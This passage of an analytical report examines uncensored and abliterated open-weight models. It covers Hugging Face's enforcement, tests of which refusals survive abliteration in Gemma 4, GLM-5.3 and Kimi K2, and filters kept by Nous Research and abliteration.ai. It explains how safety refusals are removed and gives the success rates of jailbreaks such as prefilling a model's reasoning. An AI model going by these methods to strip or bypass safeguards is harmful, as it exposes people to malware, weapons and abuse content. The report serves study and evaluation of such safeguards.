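Hugging Face's rules could discourage makers from removing all refusals, by making a model that refuses nothing riskier to publish. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the rules in force in May 2026, which prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. How they apply depends largely on the word "designed", because the maker of a general uncensored model can say it was designed to answer questions, even though it will write malicious code for anyone who asks.

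Another, stricter clause requires users to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material before they upload it, according to ConductAtlas, which appears to classify this as a rule for Australian users. The clause covers what a model could do, whatever its maker intended. Makers who had removed every refusal would find it much harder to show that they had taken such steps than makers who had kept the refusals on those two subjects. On paper, then, the policy gives at least some makers a reason to remove refusals selectively.

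In practice Hugging Face leaves thousands of general uncensored models up, which may partly reflect what its policy was written to address. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the policy centres on consent, both to what users see and to how the platform's content represents people. Making an altered text model available does not by itself violate anyone's consent, whatever a user later does with it.

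In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Stokel-Walker reported that its maker had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Several models labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated" stayed up on the same account, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. By the maker's count, that version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Nobody has published a comparison of the two versions, so the remaining one may be just as useful to an attacker. In September, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safety restrictions were removed.

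This looks like a reason to choose a general label, and Hugging Face's reporting process may strengthen it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, any user can report a repository, which opens a public discussion of the complaint. A name that mentions cyberattacks is easy to notice and complain about. GitHub is more explicit in its policy on tools for making synthetic media: it considers how a project is marketed and configured when deciding whether the project breaks the rules.

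Other models with specific labels survived, however. Stokel-Walker found several on Hugging Face that their makers offered for offensive security work, including one from huihui-ai. The makers of another said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one such model and left the others. Enforcement is also inconsistent for image generators. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of celebrities, with explicit file names, although the policy forbids them. A general label does not guarantee that a model will stay up either. Triangle104's profile and 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs does not report who removed them or why.

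One confirmed removal cannot establish how Hugging Face treats labels, and makers may not have drawn any lesson from it. The risk it suggests also applies to only some selective releases. A rule against malicious code would pose little risk to a model advertised for love scenes that still refuses requests for malware. A maker would have more reason to worry after removing only the refusals about computer security, to help defenders, and naming the model accurately. That model would be safer than a fully stripped one in every other subject, but its name would make it more likely to attract a complaint.

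## Testing which refusals survive: twenty altered models and 23 versions of Gemma 4

An uncensored release usually comes with a name, a short description and, at best, one figure for how often the model still refuses. To learn which subjects it still refuses, someone has to send it requests on each subject and sort the replies. Lin and colleagues did this for 84 models, with five prompts per subject. Separate comparisons by Sokhansanj and by a tester called DreamFast cover another 43 models. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models by March 2026, so most releases have no independent test results.

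### Twenty models and fifty prompts

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports average compliance rates of 80.0% for altered models and 19.2% for unaltered ones. Sokhansanj picked 20 altered models from 8,608 repositories, favouring large and recent ones that would still run on high-end consumer hardware, and added five originals for comparison. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, drafted the 50 prompts given to every model, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided well-known safety tests such as AdvBench because a maker may have used them to uncensor a model, which would make it look more compliant than it is with unfamiliar requests.

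The altered models' compliance rates varied considerably, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 11.4 percentage points. If all 20 models had the same true rate of 80%, chance alone would produce one of about 5.7 points, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50. The most compliant model answered nearly every prompt in full. Altered Llama models were among the least compliant, but model size made no consistent difference.

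Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least on prompts about bias, which included requests for offensive generalisations about a group and ways to reject job applicants because of their sex or origin. Sokhansanj suggests that bias may not be a priority for makers, which would be surprising, since many of them complain about political bias in the original models. Most of the 20 models were abliterated, and the harmful requests that makers use for abliteration may include few about bias.

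The refusals that mostly disappeared were those about phishing, which is a hazard by almost any definition. Someone deliberately choosing which refusals to remove would not produce this pattern, or the one Lin and colleagues found for malware and adult content.

The results by subject are rough, because most of the narrower categories had only two or three prompts. Some of the replies counted as non-compliant were also error messages or nonsense rather than refusals. These made up 3.2% of the altered models' replies, or about one in six of the 20% that Sokhansanj counted as non-compliant.

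### Twenty-three versions of one model

Sokhansanj's models were altered from different originals, so a surviving refusal could reflect the original developer's training as much as the later edit. DreamFast, in *Gemma 4 E4B* (2026), avoided this problem by comparing 23 altered versions of one small Google model with the original. DreamFast gave all 24 models the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety test, and used a language model to judge the 9,600 replies.

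DreamFast also compared the weights and found that four of the 23 versions were not abliterations. The maker of one claimed that it descended from an uncensored Heretic model, but its refusals were intact, and it complied with 123 requests, the same number as the original.

A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, and the original Gemma complied with all 100 of them. Excluding these requests lowers the original's compliance rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, but lowers that of a thoroughly altered version only from 95.5% to 94.3%. The effect therefore depends on the model, although DreamFast estimates that the copyright requests add roughly 25 points to every model's score.

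The table covers the 19 abliterated versions, including three that their makers had also fine-tuned. The median is the middle result of the 19.

| Subject | Requests | Original's compliance | Median of 19 altered versions | Lowest of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 56 | 1.8% | 87.5% | 10.7% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 7.7% | 87.7% | 26.2% |
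| Other harmful content | 22 | 0% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 11.9% | 97.0% | 44.8% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 13.8% | 98.5% | 87.7% |
| Copyright | 100 | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |

Refusals about misinformation almost vanished from every version. Refusals about dangerous chemistry and biology, harassment, and illegal activity survived in some. The original model had refused requests about those three subjects more consistently, so perhaps editing removes the weakest refusals first.

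A partial edit can therefore look like a selective one. Two nearly identical versions complied with about 90% of the misinformation requests but only 11% to 13% of those about chemistry and biology, which might suit someone who wants to remove political refusals but keep those about weapons. But both have "Obliterated" in their names, so their makers were probably not trying to keep any refusals. Both had also lost about 20 points on a school maths test. DreamFast thinks models this badly damaged cannot write coherent chemistry instructions, in which case some of the replies that did not comply were failed answers, not refusals.

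An account called Treadon came closer to choosing deliberately what to remove. One of its versions targets Gemma's habit of hedging to stay neutral rather than its refusals. This version complied with 19 of the 65 misinformation requests, up from 9 for the original, but still with only one of the 56 about chemistry and biology. So an edit can reduce caution on contested subjects and leave refusals about weapons in place, though this one also left most refusals about misinformation in place. It changed Gemma's harmless replies more than most of the abliterations did. Treadon also published an ordinary abliteration and a version with both edits.

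A maker cannot use these studies to predict which refusals will survive in a new model. Lin and colleagues found the lowest compliance on adult content, while Sokhansanj found the smallest increase on bias. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the extra refusals that a newer Gemma model kept were about malicious code, but most of DreamFast's versions of Gemma 4 had lost nearly all their refusals about cybercrime.

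Users don't seem to choose versions by which refusals survive either. The most popular of the 23, Obliteratus, had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next. It complied with 72% of the requests overall but only 27% of those about chemistry and biology, left 24 replies empty, and lost 21 points on the maths test. DreamFast attributes its popularity to a well-known promoter and to the story that an AI agent had built it unaided. Many people who think they have an uncensored Gemma 4 probably have one that refuses or fails to answer most questions about dangerous chemistry.

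### GLM-5.3 in two tests

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated attacks. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks this down by technique, with 50 runs for each. Telling the model it was in a security exercise worked in 64% of runs, and writing the start of its reasoning for it worked in 92%. After abliteration, the model complied in all 50.

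That perfect score applies only to the simulation. When Anthropic gave the abliterated model other clearly harmful requests, the model refused 2% to 12% of them, down from more than 90% before the edit. Fifty runs in one simulated setting can show that a model will carry out that kind of attack, but they are little help in predicting how it will respond to a request for a poison or a racist pamphlet.

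The makers of some altered GLM-5.3 models describe the remaining refusals in words rather than numbers. In the card for *GLM 5.3 CRACK*, dealignai writes that the edit was for cybersecurity, but that the model "often complies" with requests about weapons, chemistry, biology and harassment in the guise of education. The model still tends to refuse requests for copyrighted text. This is more than most users learn, but "often" could mean 30% of the time or 90%.

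Which refusals survive can also depend on how the user runs the model. According to the card for dealignai's *GLM 5.3 CRACK Abliterated NVFP4* (2026), the model may still decline a few "borderline social-harm topics" when set to reason less before answering. A maker who tested only the highest reasoning setting would miss those refusals.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Many makers count refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, as Heretic does, so they miss refusals worded in other ways. If a model were asked to write ransomware and instead explained how companies protect themselves from it, the reply would count as compliance. A blank reply would too, unless the program checked for it.

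A phrase search can also count a helpful answer as a refusal because it contains a warning. In a pilot benchmark of 27 models, two of them altered, the counterterrorism group Tech Against Terrorism found that 15% of replies warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. A maker who counted these replies as refusals would wrongly think the model had kept a safeguard.

Long replies are hard to classify too. One of DreamFast's fine-tuned versions reached the length limit in 90 of its 400 replies, and at least 69 of those counted as compliance. A reply that was cut off may contain all the dangerous information or little more than an introduction.

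Makers can ask a language model to judge the replies, but judges differ greatly in quality. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand, sorting them into six categories from outright refusal to full compliance, and compared the labels with those of five models:

| Judge | Chose the same one of six categories | Agreed on whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama | 71.7% | 89.0% |
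| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

A hobbyist who chose Llama 3.3, a respectable free model, as the judge would have misjudged nearly a third of the replies. The best open-weight judge, gpt-oss-120b, disagreed with Sokhansanj on 5.7% of them. That error rate is acceptable for measuring an average of 80%, but it is higher than the 3% refusal rate that Heretic reported for its version of Gemma 3. GPT-5 matched Sokhansanj's judgments almost perfectly, and Sokhansanj used it for the published results. But it was compared with only one person's judgments, and a second person might have drawn the line between evasion and partial compliance elsewhere.

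Two of the 23 versions in DreamFast's comparison have exactly the same weights, though different accounts published them. One scored 3 refusals in 400 requests and the other scored 6. The higher-scoring copy refused one request each about harassment, illegal activity and other harmful content, while the other copy refused none on those subjects. The difference must come from how the models were run or judged, so a single surviving refusal about harassment may be noise.

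### How many prompts it takes

Even if the judge classifies every response correctly, a small sample leaves the true refusal rate uncertain. If a maker finds 3 refusals in 100 requests, then at 95% confidence the result is consistent with a refusal rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5% across everything people might ask. Two models with the same score could therefore differ more than tenfold in how often they refuse.

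The uncertainty grows when the maker divides the requests by subject. Splitting 100 requests evenly among ten subjects leaves ten for each. A model that refused 26% of weapons requests would still have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of answering all ten, so seeing no refusals in ten requests is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 26% on that subject.

A maker who wants to keep refusals has to show that they are reliable, which takes more prompts. To be 95% confident that the model refuses at least 95% of requests about weapons, the maker needs 59 refusals out of 59. A model that refused exactly 95% would refuse *n* requests in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. Testing ten categories this way would take 590 prompts.

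A good model can easily fail that test. One that refuses 99% of weapons requests has only a 55% chance of refusing all 59, and if it is equally reliable in all ten categories, it has about a 0.3% chance of refusing all 590 prompts. The maker can allow one missed refusal per category, but then needs 93 prompts in each.

HarmBench is large by the standards of hobbyist testing, but it has only 56 requests about chemistry and biology and 25 about harassment. Gemma 4 as Google released it could not have met the 59-out-of-59 standard on any subject, because on each one it either complied with at least one request or had fewer than 59 to answer. A maker might reasonably settle for less certainty and use, for example, 20 prompts, but a model that answers 14% of weapons requests could still refuse all 20.

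These calculations also assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, which no published test can guarantee. Fifty variations on one request provide much less evidence than fifty different requests.

### What leaderboards reward

Makers get some public feedback from community rankings. The best known for uncensored models is the UGI ("uncensored general intelligence") leaderboard, which scores models on how much information they have, and will give, about subjects that models commonly refuse. The page for *XortronCriminalComputingConfig* (2025), the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test, advertises its first-place ranking in July 2025 among models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

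This kind of ranking is better than a phrase count in one respect, because it rightly gives no credit to evasive or empty replies, which show no knowledge. But it gives no credit to refusals either, so it penalises a model for deliberately keeping refusals of hazardous requests, just as Heretic's score does.

DreamFast reports results by subject, so readers could favor versions that refuse selectively, but its recommendations don't reward selectivity. DreamFast singles out one version for "zero refusals" and calls another, with three refusals, "near-perfect". A version called Apostate complied with 98.5% of requests about misinformation but only 57.1% of those about chemistry and biology, and it lost almost no general ability. Some users might prefer that balance, although Apostate also complied with 98.5% of requests about cybercrime. DreamFast describes the lower compliance as a tradeoff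 of Apostate's method.

### What a free benchmark still costs

Makers who have time to abliterate a small model also have the time and tools to test it. HarmBench is free and already sorted by subject, and DreamFast ran it on 24 models with a single consumer graphics card. Generating the replies took 12 hours, or half an hour per model, and judging them took about six more.

The half hour assumes that everything works. DreamFast first ran the whole test with Gemma's reasoning switched off and had to repeat it. On another run, 108 of the original model's 400 replies came back empty while the server reported success. Counting those as refusals would have made the original look much stricter than it is. Failed and repeated runs used about 36 of the 77 hours of computing in the whole project, which also measured general ability. Larger models need far more equipment. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion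 parameters, does not fit on a consumer graphics card.

A harder problem is that the test can produce dangerous replies. To find out whether a stripped model still refuses requests about chemical weapons, the maker has to ask it for help with them, and any reply that is not a refusal may contain usable instructions. The maker then has to store or delete these replies, and cannot tell whether they are accurate without expert knowledge. Having a commercial model such as GPT-5 judge them means sending them to another company, whose rules may not allow it. Testing refusals about child abuse may be a crime, because some countries ban even written depictions of it.

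None of HarmBench's seven subjects is consensual erotic fiction or ordinary political argument, so a selective maker could use it to check whether hazard refusals remain but not whether value refusals are gone. The maker would have to find or write other prompts to test those. A Gemma 4 that wrote love scenes freely and kept every refusal about weapons, malware and harassment would score about the same as the original on HarmBench, and by that score alone would look like a failed attempt at uncensoring.

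## Kimi K2: an attempt to remove only cybersecurity refusals

In July 2026 Cracken AI, a cybersecurity company in San Francisco, published a test of selective removal of refusals on 24 open-weight models. The company wanted them to answer requests about hacking but still refuse requests about other harmful subjects. The best result came from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot.

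Cracken attacks its customers' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, so it has a practical reason to object to models refusing hacking requests. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* says the work began with the company's need for the best possible model for authorised attacks. Cracken also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Next Web's *Cracken opens self-serve access to its AI-powered offensive cybersecurity platform*, it sells businesses an "unrestricted" model for offensive security. Such a product is easier to defend if hacking refusals can be removed without removing the others. Cracken's founder and chief executive, Artem Sorokin, is one of the study's three authors.

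Other security teams have the same complaint. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to attacks. OpenAI addresses this by offering special models to customers it has approved. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported on one that complies readily with authorised research into software flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained that model's successor, which followed in November, to stay within the scope that researchers set. Cracken tried to get something similar by editing an open model.

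Cracken wanted to remove only refusals about hacking, which are hazard refusals. A perfect result would be a model that writes attack code but still refuses to write love scenes, nearly the opposite of what a romance novelist wants. The experiment can show whether an edit can be confined to one subject, but it doesn't test removing value refusals while keeping hazard refusals, which is what most people who object to value refusals would choose.

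### Results on Cracken's own test

The team used ordinary abliteration. When it calculated the refusal direction from generic examples of harmful requests, refusals disappeared on all topics. Using only cybersecurity examples made the removal more selective. The table shows how often Kimi K2 refused harmful requests in Cracken's own test set before and after the edit.

| Subject | Refused before | Refused after |
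|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% |
| Privacy violations | 100% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 100% | 56% |
| Violence | 100% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 100% | 88% |
| Explicit content | 100% | 100% |

The study reports that publicly available uncensored versions of Kimi K2, which it does not name, refuse between 0% and 20% of requests in every domain. Cracken's version kept many more refusals than those versions, though it lost more than the study's summary suggests. The team concludes that a company can change a model's behaviour in one domain "without compromising other ethical boundaries", but this model had stopped refusing more than half of the requests to violate someone's privacy and nearly half of those about illegal goods.

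The study reports a selectivity factor of 13 between cybersecurity and privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The remaining refusal rates, 44% and 7%, differ by a factor of about six, and the drops in refusal rate, 56 and 93 percentage points, differ by a factor of 1.7.

Some of the drop in privacy refusals may come from overlap between the categories. A request to break into an ex-partner's email account involves both hacking and privacy, so an edit that works as intended on hacking could remove that refusal too. The team acknowledges that some requests have features of more than one domain. Where overlap is the cause, the result is less of a technical failure, but the harm to the ex-partner is the same.

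Cracken's test set has only 16 requests for explicit content, so the model's perfect refusal score in that category is uncertain. Even 16 refusals out of 16 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true refusal rate as low as 83%. The score is probably based on fewer than 16 requests, because 125 of the 306 requests in the whole set were harmless and the 16 may include some of them. The categories for privacy, illegal goods, violence and misinformation have 32 requests each, and their refusal rates match 7, 9, 12 and 14 refusals out of 16, as they would if half of each category were harmless. If half of the explicit content requests were also harmless, the model refused 8 out of 8, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 69%.

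Cracken counted refusals by searching for 31 stock phrases and did not judge the quality of the new answers about hacking. The models kept their general knowledge after the edit. None in the study lost more than 2.8 points on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

### Results on published tests

Cracken also tried the edited Kimi K2 on 360 harmful requests from three published safety tests, where the edit looked much weaker. The last column of the table gives the average fall across all 24 models the team edited with the same procedure.

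| Subject | Kimi K2 before | Kimi K2 after | Average fall across 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 88% | 51% | 15.5 points |
| Misinformation | 98% | 74% | 22.3 points |
| Harassment | 88% | 74% | 14.0 points |
| Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% | 13.3 points |
| Illegal activities | 91% | 85% | 12.3 points |
| Copyright | 50% | 40% | 8.2 points |

Kimi K2 still refused about half of the cybercrime requests, so a security tester who relied on the 7% figure would be disappointed. The team attributes this to the edited model mostly complying with requests similar to the examples used for the edit, and complying less often as requests differed more from them. Cracken built its own test set around the work it does, while the published tests cover cybercrime more broadly.

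The edit had less effect on the published tests but was still selective. On Cracken's test, refusals about cybersecurity fell 3.4 times as far as the average for the other five subjects, compared with 2.8 times on the published tests. The model also kept more of its refusals on other subjects in the published tests, but it still answered about 6 of the 50 chemical and biological requests, all of which it had refused before the edit. It also continued to refuse some cybersecurity requests.

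### The same edit on 24 models

After the Kimi K2 result, the team applied a fixed procedure to models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to Kimi K2's trillion. Refusals about misinformation fell furthest on average, although the procedure used only cybersecurity examples. The team speculates that a subject's harmfulness affects how much editing it takes to remove refusals about it. Misinformation refusals also disappeared most easily in DreamFast's comparison of Gemma 4 versions. Someone trying to remove only cybersecurity refusals may therefore reduce misinformation refusals even more.

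Individual models varied widely around the averages. Mistral Large hardly changed, while Phi-4-mini lost refusals in every domain. Some models refused copyright requests more often after the edit. Kimi K2 was the only model in which cybercrime refusals fell clearly further than refusals on every other subject. The team describes only one other model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, as highly selective.

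The poor success rate of two out of 24 partly reflects the experiment's design. Cracken tried several sets of examples to get a good result on Kimi K2, then applied the same examples to the other models without adapting them. Careful work on a particular model might have done better. Kimi K2's figures may overstate the method's success, because the team kept trying on that model until it got the result it wanted.

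Model size was a poor predictor of the outcome. The edit cut refusals by up to 38.9 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but by only 1.4 in the 14-billion-parameter version. Cracken found that the method of safety training was the best predictor, and that models trained by direct preference optimisation lost the most refusals. But the groups are small, and some contain only one developer's models, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from everything else that developer did. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 is also an exception, because most other models trained by its method lost few refusals. The study is inconsistent about some models as well. GLM-4.7, for example, is described as fully resistant in the text but classed as partly susceptible in the appendix.

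Cracken notes that tools such as Heretic can uncensor models that resisted its own procedure, but that these tools remove refusals in all domains. With the tools now available, removing all refusals may therefore be the only way to uncensor those models.

### Why cybersecurity may be an easy case

Cracken also calculated a separate refusal direction for each subject in five models and compared the directions by their cosine, where 1 means identical. Cybersecurity was the most distinct subject in Cracken's own test set, and its direction had average cosines of 0.56 to 0.70 with the others. The directions for violence and illegal goods had a cosine of 0.94.

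In the earlier toy calculation, removing one subject's direction also removes a share of another subject's signal equal to the square of the cosine between the two directions. Removing the cybersecurity direction would therefore remove 31% to 49% of the signal for another subject (0.56² and 0.70²), while removing the violence direction would remove 88% of the signal for illegal goods (0.94²). These shares do not translate directly into refusals, and Kimi K2 was not among the five models. Still, a thriller writer who wants a model to describe violence freely but refuse to help anyone buy an illegal gun would probably have a harder task than Cracken did.

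Research on Chinese political censorship provides better evidence on value refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried eight versions of their edit on the 80-billion-parameter Qwen. Only one reduced refusals of the political questions to 45% or less while keeping refusals of harmful requests above 84%. The team considered 30% to 40% a reasonable target for political refusals, rather than zero, because some of the questions encouraged insurrection or acts with severe legal consequences. So the researchers thought a model might rightly decline some requests even on a subject that seems to involve only value refusals.

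### Other ways to be selective

Two other papers report selective control over refusals. *RepIt* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports removing refusals on a chosen subject while keeping most others in five models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters, using a single workstation graphics card. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reports adding or removing refusals by category while a model is running, and most of its experiments could be repeated within an hour. The second method does not change the weights, so someone making an uncensored model could not share the result as an ordinary model file.

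A maker can also train a model to do the wanted work instead of removing its refusals directly. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) compares the two approaches on three small Qwen models. It scores each version from 0 to 1 on authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and records how often that version complied with harmful requests outside that work.

| Version | Score on security tasks | Harmful requests answered |
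|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 10% |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on authorised security tasks | 0.87 | 13% |

Removing the refusal direction barely improved the security work and greatly increased harmful answers elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the security work improved it far more and only slightly increased harmful answers. Each model received only ten harmful requests, so the difference between 10% and 13% is one reply in 30. The tasks were also defensive, and the models may have improved mainly because they learned how to do them. Fine-tuning on repair work might not make a model willing to attack a system, which is what Cracken's customers pay for.

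### The cost compared with a hobbyist's

Cracken's whole study took about 600 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), an average of 25 for each model, including several strengths of the edit. If a data-centre processor rents for $3 to $4 an hour, the total would be about $1,800 to $2,400, which a small company and some hobbyists could afford. Heretic's *Fully automatic censorship removal for language models* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama takes about 45 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Most hobbyists couldn't work with Kimi K2 in any case, because its weights take up more than a terabyte.

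Removing only cybersecurity refusals took extra computing, but most of the added effort went into writing examples and testing, which Heretic's users can skip. Cracken needed people who knew enough about security to write examples that separated hostile requests from legitimate ones on the same subject, and its early attempts failed. It then had to test both the refusals it wanted to keep and those it wanted to remove. It used 666 requests in two sets, and the second set considerably changed the findings. A hobbyist who had run only the first would have published the model with a reported figure of 7%.

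Cracken found that a set of examples that worked well on Kimi K2 was highly selective on only one of the other 23 models. This is discouraging for hobbyists who might share the work by writing examples for erotica or politics once and reusing them on many models. Someone who tried the 24 models in random order would have to edit about eight, on average, to reach one of the two on which the set worked well. Most makers, however, start with a particular new model that they want to uncensor.

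A company can recover such costs from customers, but most producers of uncensored models give them away. Cracken also decided not to publish the weights of its edited models, so its selective version of Kimi K2 isn't available on Hugging Face and outsiders can't test it.

Even for security work, the benefit of removing refusals is uncertain. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared ordinary and abliterated versions of a DeepSeek model and a GLM model on finding and exploiting software flaws in isolated test systems. In one of four main comparisons, the abliterated version did clearly better, completing 36 of 120 tasks against 22. But in results from commercial providers for the same 120 tasks, the abliterated version completed 56 and the ordinary one 69. The paper reports no identified refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the ordinary models, although the excerpts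 were too incomplete to rule refusals out. If an ordinary model already does the work, a security tester gains little from removing some or all of its refusals.

Newer models may also have fewer cybersecurity refusals to remove. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in tests by American and British government institutes, the safeguards of Moonshot's later Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A firm in Cracken's position might be able to use such a model unaltered and keep any other refusals it has.

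### Impossible, unreliable or dearer?

Selective removal is possible. Kimi K2's refusals about hacking fell much further than its other refusals on both test sets, and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen lost most of its political refusals without measurably losing refusals of harmful requests. But selective removal is unreliable, because the same procedure gives very different results on different models, and even the best results are partial. This unreliability causes most of the extra work. Someone who wants to remove only some refusals has to test for failed attempts and try again, while someone removing all of them can accept almost any edit that leaves the model coherent.

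A program like Heretic could reduce the work of removing only selected refusals if it also measured how well the edited model kept the refusals its maker wanted. This would still require a model in which those refusals can be separated from the rest, and so far the only dependable way to find out is to edit the model and test it.

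## Hermes 4 and abliteration.ai: developers who kept some limits

Cracken kept its selective model private, so it never had to decide what strangers should be able to do with it. The companies Nous Research and abliteration.ai offer models to the public that refuse very little, but both have made exceptions for harm to children and for self-harm. Nous Research made its exceptions in the test it uses to count refusals, and abliteration.ai made them in a filter that checks requests before they reach the model.

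### Three categories scored the other way round

Nous Research released Hermes 4 in August 2025 as a family of open-weight models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Nous built the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other two on Meta's Llama 3.1, and trained them on about five million examples. The method is closer to Hartford's retraining of LLaMA than to abliteration, but on a much larger scale. The largest model took 71,616 hours of processor time, about 120 times as much as Cracken's whole study.

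Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) call the models "neutrally-aligned" in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* and describe a refusal test named RefusalBench. They wrote 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were refusals. A model earns credit for answering in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which are "minor specific harm", exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The first almost certainly means harm to minors, since there would be little reason to single out slight harms for refusal.

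| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4, 14 billion parameters | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4, 70 billion | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 42.2 | 23.4 |

On the same test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.3. Grok 4, a mainstream commercial model from xAI, scored 51.3, higher than the largest Hermes 4 model without reasoning.

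These totals don't show whether Hermes 4 refuses requests in the three special categories. If the prompts are spread evenly, those categories account for about 9% of the score. The largest model could have reached 57.1 by refusing every prompt in them and answering 53% of the others, or by refusing none of them and answering 63% of the rest. Nous Research published all the replies along with the models, so anyone could check which is closer.

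The assumption that prompts are spread evenly across categories is doubtful. If they were, a model that refused everything would score about 9, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the most cautious models in the comparison, scored 4.8. Either the three categories contain fewer prompts than average, or gpt-oss-20b answered some of their prompts. It may have responded to a prompt about suicide with sympathy and a helpline number, which is a good reply but might not count as a refusal.

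Teknium and colleagues describe no training step meant to teach or protect these refusals. The reversed scoring therefore shows how Nous Research wanted the model to behave, but doesn't establish that it behaves that way. Even if the company used the score to choose between versions, the incentive would be weak, because a version that lost all three kinds of refusal but answered the prompts in four more of the other categories would score higher.

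Nous Research decided that some refusals were correct and built that into its measure, while Heretic's score has no such provision. But Nous Research did not choose those refusals by separating hazard refusals from value refusals. Leading models typically refuse to help with weapons and malware, so the other 29 categories presumably include both, and Hermes 4 would lose credit for refusing those requests.

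### A filter in front of the model

At the end of August 2026, abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto startup, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had modified to remove the refusals. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". But a spokesperson said its models would not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

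The company's documents describe these limits as part of the service around the model. Its page *What is abliteration* says "the base inference is unrestricted". An older version of the home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, has a menu of subjects users can block, with a note underneath that self-harm and sexual content involving minors "are always blocked".

*LLM image moderation API*, which abliteration.ai updated in May 2026, explains how the blocking works. The company sends the text of each customer request to OpenAI's free moderation service, which classifies it by subject, and sends any images separately. If the classifier flags anything, the customer receives an error message and the model never processes the request. Customers cannot turn this check off on the ordinary service. The company complains on its home page about other AI providers deciding what people can ask,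 but it relies on OpenAI to identify the requests it blocks.

The documents are inconsistent about how much the filter blocks. The moderation page also lists violence, hate, harassment and "illicit" content, and says any flagged item makes the whole request fail. Taken literally, that policy would block much of the hacking work the company advertises. The spokesperson's shorter list matches the older home page and is more plausible for a product marketed as not refusing requests.

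A filter of this kind offers less protection when the model behind it has no refusals. If the filter misses a request for sexual writing about a child, an ordinary model will probably decline it anyway, but abliteration.ai uses a model that its makers have altered to answer. The moderation page describes checks on what customers send, but none on what the model writes back. As of May 2026, the company also passed videos to the model unchecked and did not compare images with databases of known child abuse material, though it planned to add both checks before a public launch.

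For everything else, abliteration.ai sells customers a way to set their own limits. The documentation for its *Policy Gateway* describes a layer between the customer's application and the model that can allow, rewrite, summarise or refuse a message, or send it to a person for review. Prices start at $300 a month, according to the product's sales page. These limits stay outside the model, unlike the values added in Hartford's composable alignment.

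Customers can block categories that OpenAI's classifier recognises, or write lists of forbidden terms. The lists have the same problem as Hartford's word filter. A hospital that banned the word "ransomware" would also block a request for help recovering from an attack. Customers can also set a policy to switch off temporarily if it begins refusing too many requests. That protects a business from a badly written rule, but it could also suspend a sound rule during a burst of abuse.

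### The case for security work and its critics

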